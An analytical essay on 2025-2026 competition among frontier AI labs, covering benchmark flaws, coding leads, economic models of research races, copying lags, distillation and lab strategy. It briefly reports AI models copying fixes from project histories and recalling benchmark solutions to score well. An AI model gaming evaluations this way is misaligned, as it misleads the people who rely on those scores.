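OpenAI found that frontier models had already seen some of the benchmark problems. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problems from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but that the project had only added in a later version.

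OpenAI had a motive to find fault with SWE-bench Verified, since it was slightly behind Anthropic on the benchmark when it recommended dropping it. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages and requires longer, more realistic code changes. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review, which a researcher checked, found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken. Engineers put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI estimated about 30%.

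Some tests are so strict that they reject correct answers, which lowers scores, while others check so little that an incomplete answer passes, which raises them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

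### How large Anthropic's lead was in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro was wider than any of the SWE-bench Verified margins in the table above. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share a base model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while Anthropic limits Mythos to selected partners. Fable led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 21 points on SWE-bench Pro, 80.0% to 58.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives a model tasks to complete by typing commands, Fable led by less than one point, 84.3% to 83.4%.

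Flaws in the benchmark may have exaggerated the larger gap, but they probably don't account for all of it. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) found a similar margin on a different coding test. CodingFleet lists a 23.6-point gap on a third test, FrontierCode, using scores the developers reported.

The Terminal-Bench gap is hard to interpret because the two models used different harnesses, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex program, while Anthropic tested Fable with a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent, according to Agentpedia, a blog about AI agents. Fable's safeguards also interrupted 20.9% of its trials and sent them to a fallback. If all those trials had counted as failures, Fable's score could have been as low as 63.4%.

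Outside testers had the same trouble. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers could either retry a refused task on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. The article also reports that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index.

Running every model in the same harness can remove a small lead. OpenLM, a site that collects benchmark results, lists SWE-bench scores from summer 2025 for models that all used the OpenHands harness. Grok 4 solved 72.6% of the problems, GPT-5 72.5% and an Anthropic model from August 72.1%. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than OpenAI had announced. Grok 4 came first, although xAI never held the record in the table above.

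Labs also report different scores for the same model. Anthropic announced a score of 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek listed it at 50.8% in its January 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1, which is above Anthropic's figure for Claude but below DeepSeek's. Differences of less than two points, which decided five of the ten changes in the table, are too small to show which lab was ahead.

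Some organizations now run the tests themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing all models in a uniform setup, and SWE-bench keeps a separate ranking of models run in the same simple harness. These comparisons are fairer, though a common harness can suit one lab's models better than another's.

### The lead since the summer of 2026

Anthropic's 21-point lead didn't last. In July, its new Claude Opus 5 came first on Terminal-Bench 3.0, completing 43.5% of the tasks. But it only tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

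The next table shows the two labs' scores through the autumn. FrontierSWE v2 tests coding. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 is closer to research, because the model has to plan a scientific investigation, carry it out on a computer and check its own work. Most of the scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Release | Model | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
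|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 69.9% (Fable) | 74.6% (Mythos) |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | About 77% |

The last figure, about 77%, is an estimate that adds nine points to GPT-6 Astra's 68.1%. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The estimate assumes that both labs tested GPT-6 Astra in the same way.

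On the science test, OpenAI led by 15.5 points in September, Anthropic led by 6.5 in early November, and OpenAI led again eight days later by perhaps 2.5. The last gap may be due to chance, since Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, puts the standard error in Anthropic's September results at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close behind, scoring within five points of GPT-6 Astra on both tests.

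### Whether the coding leader became the overall leader

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks and in every case for less than 100 days.

This count makes the competition look more open than it was, because the new leader often came from the same lab as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data but covers a period that may end later, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4.

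Counting by lab also shows that different labs usually led in coding and overall. Anthropic held the SWE-bench Verified record during five periods between October 2024 and June 2026. On Epoch AI's scores, an OpenAI model topped the ECI for nearly all of that time, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead for about three weeks in late 2025. When Google or OpenAI led in both, it generally took both leads with the same release, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. This suggests that those models were better overall, rather than that a coding lead later spread to other areas.

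The June 2026 results fit the opposing view better. More than six months after Claude Opus 4.5 took the coding record, Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. ProPakistani reports that Epoch AI ranked Fable 5 first, by 161 points to 160, which gave Anthropic its first overall lead since 2024. However, Epoch AI's published data for the seven-week study put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds models and tests, so a lead this small can reverse.

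By November, Anthropic led overall as well as on FrontierSWE v2. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. It also scored 64.9% on a simulated robot-control test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The decisive view predicts that a coding leader will improve this quickly at very different tasks.

But Anthropic didn't lead everywhere. Gemini 4 Carbon was still slightly better at automating business tasks. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed one legal test at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate. OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks, and including them could change the margin a lot.

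### Tenures and margins

A lab can stay ahead for a long time without widening its lead, so tenures and margins have to be read together. OpenAI's run at the top of the ECI, which began in December 2025, is the best available example. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each OpenAI model that took the top spot with the best model another lab had released by then.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | OpenAI's lead in ECI points |
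|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 |
| June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 |

From February to April, the lead grew, as it would if the advantage compounded. Five points was worth about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, but Anthropic then closed almost the whole gap in 47 days. The lab pulling ahead overall also didn't hold the coding record, so its growing lead is poor evidence that coding skill was the cause.

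The coding scores don't show a compounding lead either. The SWE-bench Verified margins rose and fell without a trend. Anthropic had a large lead on SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had no such lead on other tests. There may still be a small compounding effect hidden by other advances. If one lab's research ran 10% faster than a rival's, it would gain about five weeks a year, and a single good release from the rival could cancel that.

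Benchmarks also become worse at showing a wide lead as scores approach 100%. If one lab scores 90%, no rival can lead it by more than 10 points. Newer tests leave more room. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs from scratch over days or weeks. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The more serious problem is that public scores cover only the models that labs choose to test in public. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, labs now release a model every two to six weeks and keep stronger ones for their own research. A lab whose internal agents were pulling far ahead could keep its public lead small by releasing a model only slightly better than its rivals' models. In April, for example, the ECI put OpenAI five points ahead, but it had no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic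 had already built and which beat GPT-5.5 by 19 points on SWE-bench Pro.

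## Whether a lead grows or is copied

A lab with the best research agents gains a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't soon match them. In published benchmark scores, rivals have usually caught up within months. Economists have long studied the same problem in other industries, where rivals sometimes catch up with the research leader and sometimes fall further behind.

### Leaders that pull away and followers that catch up

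In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the leader or the laggard works harder when two firms compete over many years. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff, meaning profits minus the cost of effort.

Suppose two labs each make $10 billion a year in profit when they are level. If one gets a step ahead, it makes $18 billion and its rival makes $6 billion. If it gets two steps ahead, it makes $30 billion and its rival makes $2 billion. The leader gains $12 billion from its second step, while the rival would gain only $4 billion by catching up. The leader therefore has more reason to spend on research, and its lead tends to grow. Economists call this increasing dominance. If the second step added only $1 billion to the leader's profit, the rival would have more reason to spend,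 and the gap would tend to close.

Profits alone don't determine the outcome. Budd and colleagues also found cases in which the firms' efforts and the path of the race reinforce each other, so that the laggard works harder even though every other effect favors the leader.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, notes that earlier results on increasing dominance, including a more general model by Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler, all rely on the competitors' combined payoffs rising as the gap between them widens. He shows that a leader can pull away without this effect, because a laggard has a reason to gamble. In his example, two laboratories looking for a better superconductor must each choose which ceramic to try. If both try the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard can catch up only by trying a different one, even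 if it is less promising.

For example, suppose the better ceramic has a 50% chance of working and the other has a 45% chance. If the leader tries the better one and the laggard tries the other, the laggard gains a step 22.5% of the time and loses one 27.5% of the time. This gives the laggard a chance of catching up, but on average it falls further behind. Cabral proves his result for two firms when the leader is far ahead and the paths are almost equally good. He suspects that a race with more competitors would be more complicated, and there are at least five frontier labs.

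In other models, the competitors stay close together. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied firms competing for a single patent. If a follower has to catch up before it can overtake, and the leader can see it catching up, the leader can always speed up in time to stay ahead. The follower then gives up, so even a small head start decides the race. But if the follower can jump ahead before the leader reacts, both have a reason to keep competing. Labs that hide their best AI models from each other are closer to the second case, because none can be sure it is ahead.

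In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Philippe Aghion and colleagues assume that a laggard must match the leader's technology before passing it, but that copying is easier than inventing something new. Equally advanced firms often do the most research, because getting ahead frees them from a price war. A firm already ahead has less to gain from another step. In a simple version of the model, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous step whenever the leader takes a new one, so the gap never exceeds one step.

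These models generally assume that a given amount of research effort produces the same progress at either firm, apart from the help a follower gets from copying. In Cabral's example, a ceramic works or doesn't work whichever laboratory tries it. Automating AI research would make this assumption false, because the leader's better agents would get more progress out of the same effort. A leader could then increase its lead even if it had no more reason to spend than its rival. But agents are already good at reproducing known results, so they could also help the follower copy faster.

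### How a lead leaks

Published methods are the easiest to copy. Rivals also learn from a release that something is possible, even if the lab explains little about how it did it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

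Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different labs gossip. Epoch AI points out that staff move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French lab Mistral AI, but the richest labs also hire from smaller ones and can pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A frontier lab can therefore gain secrets from its rivals as well as lose them.

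A rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, according to Epoch AI, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. The table shows test scores for models distilled from R1. Active parameters are the adjustable values a model uses for each token. MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

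| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of it on AIME, which is much harder. On GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore give a rival much of the leader's ability, but a small copy won't have all of it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of broad capability with several times less computing power.

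A lab also loses some of its lead when it sells its coding agent to a competitor, which gets a faster way of doing research rather than a finished discovery. In an earlier example, lab A worked at 1.5 times the normal pace of research and lab B at 1.2 times, so A gained 3.6 months on B every year. If B could buy a slightly older version of A's agent and work at 1.4 times the normal pace, A would gain only 1.2 months a year, though it could spend the money from the sale on chips. B may not want to send its research code through a competitor's servers, and A may refuse to sell to it. The effect is also small when B's own agents are almost as good.

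Leaks could speed up the whole field as well as close gaps. Burtsev compares two invented groups of three labs. In one, the labs share little and the leader has the strongest feedback from its own improvements, so the gaps between them gradually widen. In the other, every lab's own feedback is weaker, but the labs learn a lot from each other. The sharing group puts in 20% less research effort, yet one of its labs reaches the model's higher capability threshold after 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 years for the secretive group. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts.

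### What rivals can't easily copy

Keeping a model unreleased stops several of these leaks. Rivals can't train on its outputs or buy access to it, and they may not know what it can do. Copying then starts only when the lab releases the model or someone discloses information about it.

Private research code is harder to copy than a model's behavior, because outputs show what a model can do but don't include its training software, its data, or the failed experiments. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that distillation can't fully replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A lab that wants to do that kind of reinforcement learning still has to build and run the training environments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy what works.

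Even a lab that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would still have to train a new model of its own. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that might take, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Better agents could help a rival work out a method faster, but they would shorten the training run less.

Copying does least to remove an advantage in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that imitation and distillation can make up for a tenfold difference. It also expects the difference to matter more over the next few years, because a lab with more chips can run more copies of the best AI systems on its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

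A lab with few chips may also gain less from the methods it copies, because some improvements work better in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to the amount of computing power a lab has. For example, two labs might have the same algorithms, rated at 100, but computing power of 100 and 10. If a lab's score were simply its algorithms multiplied by its computing power, the labs would score 10,000 and 1,000. In the extreme case, the lab with fewer chips can use only a tenth of what its algorithms offer, so it scores 100, and a tenfold difference in chips produces a hundredfold difference in results. The real effect is probably between these two cases.

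This helps the richest labs stay ahead of other labs, but it does little to protect a lead over a rival with as many chips.

### How far ahead a leader can get

The copying lag, the time a rival needs to match an advance, limits the leader's advantage. In the example of labs A and B, algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the normal pace of research. A's research runs at 1.5 times that pace, so its efficiency grows by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, each year. If B copies every advance after four months, B is always at least as efficient as A was four months earlier. A's efficiency grows by a factor of 5.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.7 in four months, so A can be at most about 1.7 times as efficient as B.

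The general formula is

largest gap = 3^(research speed × copying lag in years).

The table shows how the limit changes with the lag and with A's research speed.

| Copying lag | A works at 1.5 times normal speed | A works at 3 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 12 months | 5.2-fold | 27-fold |

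If the two labs start level and B works at 1.2 times the normal speed, A takes 20 months to reach the limit, where it is 1.7 times as efficient as B. From then on, A's discoveries reach B as fast as A makes new ones, and the gap stops growing. The gap stops growing after 10 months if the lag is two months, and after 40 months if the lag is eight. These figures assume that B discovers nothing that A doesn't already have. If it does, the gap is smaller.

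A 1.7-fold gap isn't very large. It amounts to about 3.6 points on the ECI by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how capability responds to efficiency, or roughly three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If A also has more chips, that advantage adds to the gap.

But this limit stays fixed only if A's research speed is constant. In the earlier example with feedback, A's speed rose from 1.5 times normal in the first year to 1.95 in the second and about 2.5 in the third. With a constant lag of four months, the largest possible gap would rise from 1.7-fold to 2.0-fold and then 2.5-fold. To stop the gap from growing, B would have to shorten its lag as fast as A sped up. A lead can therefore keep growing despite copying, but only if research accelerates faster than copying does. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in an acceleration, even small differences in technical skill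 between companies could lead to large differences in capability.

### Measured lags

The best public data on lags concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It considered the closed model significantly better unless the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of estimates, each made from a random resample of the benchmark scores.

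That test is generous to open models. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists longer lags for particular skills, including cybersecurity and a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models, many of which are open, with American ones.

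| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

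The ECI lag for open models has grown slightly, and the true lag may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. But open models may be becoming more useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

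None of these figures measures copying alone. Open models come mostly from labs with far fewer chips, which probably makes the lag longer than between two frontier labs. Developers of open models also invent things themselves, which shortens the lag. For a frontier lab with plenty of chips, four to seven months is more likely an upper estimate of the time needed to match a rival's released model.

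The lag behind unreleased models is longer, but nobody outside the labs has measured it. Epoch AI says that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the gap, though it doesn't say by how much. Individual cases give some idea. OpenAI released o3 about four months after announcing it, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. Both labs must have had the announced models for some time before announcing them.

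If a lab uses each model privately for four months and rivals need another four to copy it, they trail the lab by eight months. In the example, lab A could then be three times as efficient as lab B in its own research, though the gap would appear to be only 1.7-fold judging by its released models.

A hidden lead of this kind should eventually show up as releases that keep arriving well ahead of rivals'. Mythos Preview looked like such a release in April, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's newest public model on other tests. That took OpenAI about five months, whether it copied some of Anthropic's methods or found its own.

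## Where the labs put their money, computing power and access

If the people who run the labs believe that a lead in coding decides the competition, they should be willing to give up other products, sales and computing power to get it. Some did so in 2026. But a lab can put coding first because customers pay well for coding agents or because the same agents speed up its own research.

Labs sometimes make different choices depending on whether they mainly want revenue or faster research. A lab that mainly wants revenue will sell its best agent to anyone who pays and shut down products that lose money. If it mainly wants faster research, it will run agents on chips that could have served customers and try to keep its best agents away from competitors.

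### OpenAI's turn to coding

In 2025, OpenAI released a video app called Sora, a web browser called Atlas and shopping features for ChatGPT, and was developing a hardware device. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". In March 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Anthropic had released far fewer products and stayed out of audio, image and video generation.

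Sora was the most prominent product to be shut down. It reached first place in Apple's App Store, but then its usage stopped growing. OpenAI first planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, but soon announced that it would close the app and that ChatGPT wouldn't generate videos either. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* attributes the closure mainly to money and chips, since Sora used a lot of computing power without making a profit and OpenAI was preparing for a possible share offering. Sora had also drawn complaints about unauthorized videos of public figures, so OpenAI had reasons to close it that were unrelated to coding.

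Simo's reported remarks were about customers, particularly businesses, for whom she wanted OpenAI to "nail productivity". Outside analysts gave the same explanation in Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said business customers bring larger and more predictable revenue, and the return on coding tools is clearer. Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group said consumer AI products were quickly becoming interchangeable. But Simo was responsible for products, so she would naturally talk about customers, and OpenAI had already announced in 2025 that it wanted to automate part of its research.

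In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's latest Gemini model topped the leaderboards. He delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI's chief operating officer called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). By March 2026, the main threat was Anthropic and the priority was coding. This shift looks more like a response to whichever rival was hurting OpenAI most than the result of a settled belief that coding decides the competition.

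The change still made the two labs more alike. OpenAI could have kept video as a specialty, since Anthropic had no video product, but it chose to put more effort into Anthropic's strongest market.

That market soon included much more than programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June 2026, Codex was producing 64% of the text that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. Since February, the number of weekly Codex users at these customers had grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal figure represents fewer people than it suggests, because few lawyers used Codex to begin with. For example, if customers had 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers using it in February, these growth rates would add about 1,070 lawyers and 40,000 engineers. Still, a lab could invest heavily in a coding agent because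 it expects to sell it to every office worker, whether or not the agent helps with AI research.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in 2026, made the largest bet on coding. In April it announced a partnership with the coding tool Cursor. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion fee, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. In June SpaceX chose to buy Cursor with its own shares, and it completed the purchase on August 14.

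The $60 billion SpaceX paid for Cursor is about 30 times the company's annualized revenue, which had passed $2 billion by March. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion even without the purchase, so buying Cursor cost it an extra $50 billion, which is still 25 times revenue. A buyer might pay this much simply because it expects sales to keep growing very fast.

The stated purpose of the partnership was to combine Cursor's product with the computing power of SpaceX and xAI, including the Colossus data centers. xAI had never held the SWE-bench Verified record, and the purchase gave it a popular product through which to sell its Grok models. Cursor's users could also help improve those models, because the way programmers accept, reject and correct an agent's work can serve as training data. R&D World notes that GitHub decided to train models on such data from many users of its own coding assistant.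 SpaceX may get less of this data because Cursor attracted developers partly by promising some of them that it wouldn't retain their data, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

### Refusing to sell to competitors

A lab gives up revenue when it turns away a paying customer, so its refusals help show what else it values. Anthropic refused two customers in 2025. In June, it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after press reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to reserve it for long-term customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4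 billion.

In August 2025, Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code in violation of its terms, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI test Claude for safety and compare it with other models. This is the clearest case of a lab refusing to let a rival's developers use its coding agent. But the terms protect Anthropic's sales as well as its research, because a competing product takes customers whether or not it speeds up AI research.

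A year later, on August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that he admitted xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI also said that it had to make sure customers used its upcoming model, Astra, within its terms, and that its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

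OpenAI's stated reason was trust, but part of the complaint was about copying. A company that owns a coding tool could try to collect the answers a competitor's model gives through it and use them as training data. OpenAI had a reason to prevent this even if it saw coding only as a market.

The refusal partly took effect before November, because OpenAI also said it wouldn't supply Cursor with future models, and it released GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. At the end of August, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said he was talking to OpenAI about a solution. He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so OpenAI wasn't giving up much of Cursor's business.

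The planned cutoff also left Cursor's users other ways to use OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that they could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI would also keep supporting its own coding extensions, which work alongside Cursor. This suggests that OpenAI didn't mean to deprive Cursor's users of its coding models altogether. Its decision is better evidence of a dispute with Musk and a fear of copying than of a plan to keep research agents scarce.

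Anthropic did the opposite. Its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor and said he was excited about what Cursor would do at SpaceX. Anthropic was now expanding its sales through a rival's tool, although it had cut off Windsurf a year earlier because a rival might buy it. Claude handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so leaving would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. It may also have considered xAI a weaker competitor than OpenAI. Either way, Anthropic was willing to let a competitor's subsidiary sell its coding models when the business was large enough.

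### How much OpenAI spends on its own agents

The best evidence of a research motive is that OpenAI's own researchers use agents on a scale few customers could afford. The table shows what this use would cost at OpenAI's prices for outside developers. A researcher at the 90th percentile makes heavier use of agents than 90% of the others.

| Period in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Reported by |
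|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 | OpenAI |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | TechRadar |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | OpenAI |

The median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in two months. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds the same pace by fitting trends to the data. That pace can't continue for long, because after another 12 doublings the median researcher would be using about $10 million worth of agent work every day.

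The October figures also imply a minimum total. In a group of 1,000 researchers, at least 100 would use $23,000 or more a day, and another 400 would use between $2,400 and $23,000. At list prices, their combined use would be at least $3.26 million a day, or more than $800 million over a working year. OpenAI's own costs are lower, because its list prices presumably include a profit. But if it is so short of chips that it has to turn away customers, the list price is closer to the revenue it gives up by using the agents itself.

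At October's rate, a working year of the median researcher's agent use would cost about 1.7 times what a junior research scientist at OpenAI earns. OpenAI evidently considers agents more than a convenience for its researchers. Anthropic seems to have made a similar choice, since Rai reports that the value of Claude's internal use exceeds the company's monthly employee costs.

Agents also take chips away from experiments. Their share of OpenAI's research computing power rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10%, for example, would have turned agents from a negligible use of research chips into a major one.

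In OpenAI's staff survey, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep the agents. If that judgment is right, running agents is worthwhile as long as they use less than about 30% of a team's chips. The trade was hypothetical, so the actual spending is stronger evidence.

The text that agents produced for a typical research employee at OpenAI rose 124-fold between December 2025 and the company's September report, more than in any other part of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This doesn't necessarily mean that managers gave research priority, because researchers write a lot of code and would find coding agents useful in almost any company.

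### Revenue, research or both

The product decisions of 2026 mostly fit the revenue motive. OpenAI closed an unprofitable app and focused on paying customers, and Anthropic kept selling Claude through Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers* notes that both companies were heading toward public share offerings when OpenAI changed course in March. A company about to sell shares has a particular reason to show investors large and predictable revenue. The revenue motive does not easily explain OpenAI's internal use of agents, because nobody pays OpenAI for it.

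OpenAI gave other reasons for automating research in its September report, saying that this could lower the cost of advanced AI, help solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and build defenses against dangerous AI. None of these reasons is about getting ahead of competitors. But a company would be unlikely to state that motive in a report meant partly to reassure the public, so its absence is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't have it.

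The two motives support each other, because revenue pays for chips and better research produces models that earn more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) found that between April and November, the average active business user's weekly requests to its frontier reasoning models grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all of its models grew 1.4-fold. Customers were shifting toward the most capable models, which gives a lab a commercial reason to do better research. Usage also grew somewhat faster in departments where a new model had improved more on a test of professional tasks, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments and could easily be due to chance.

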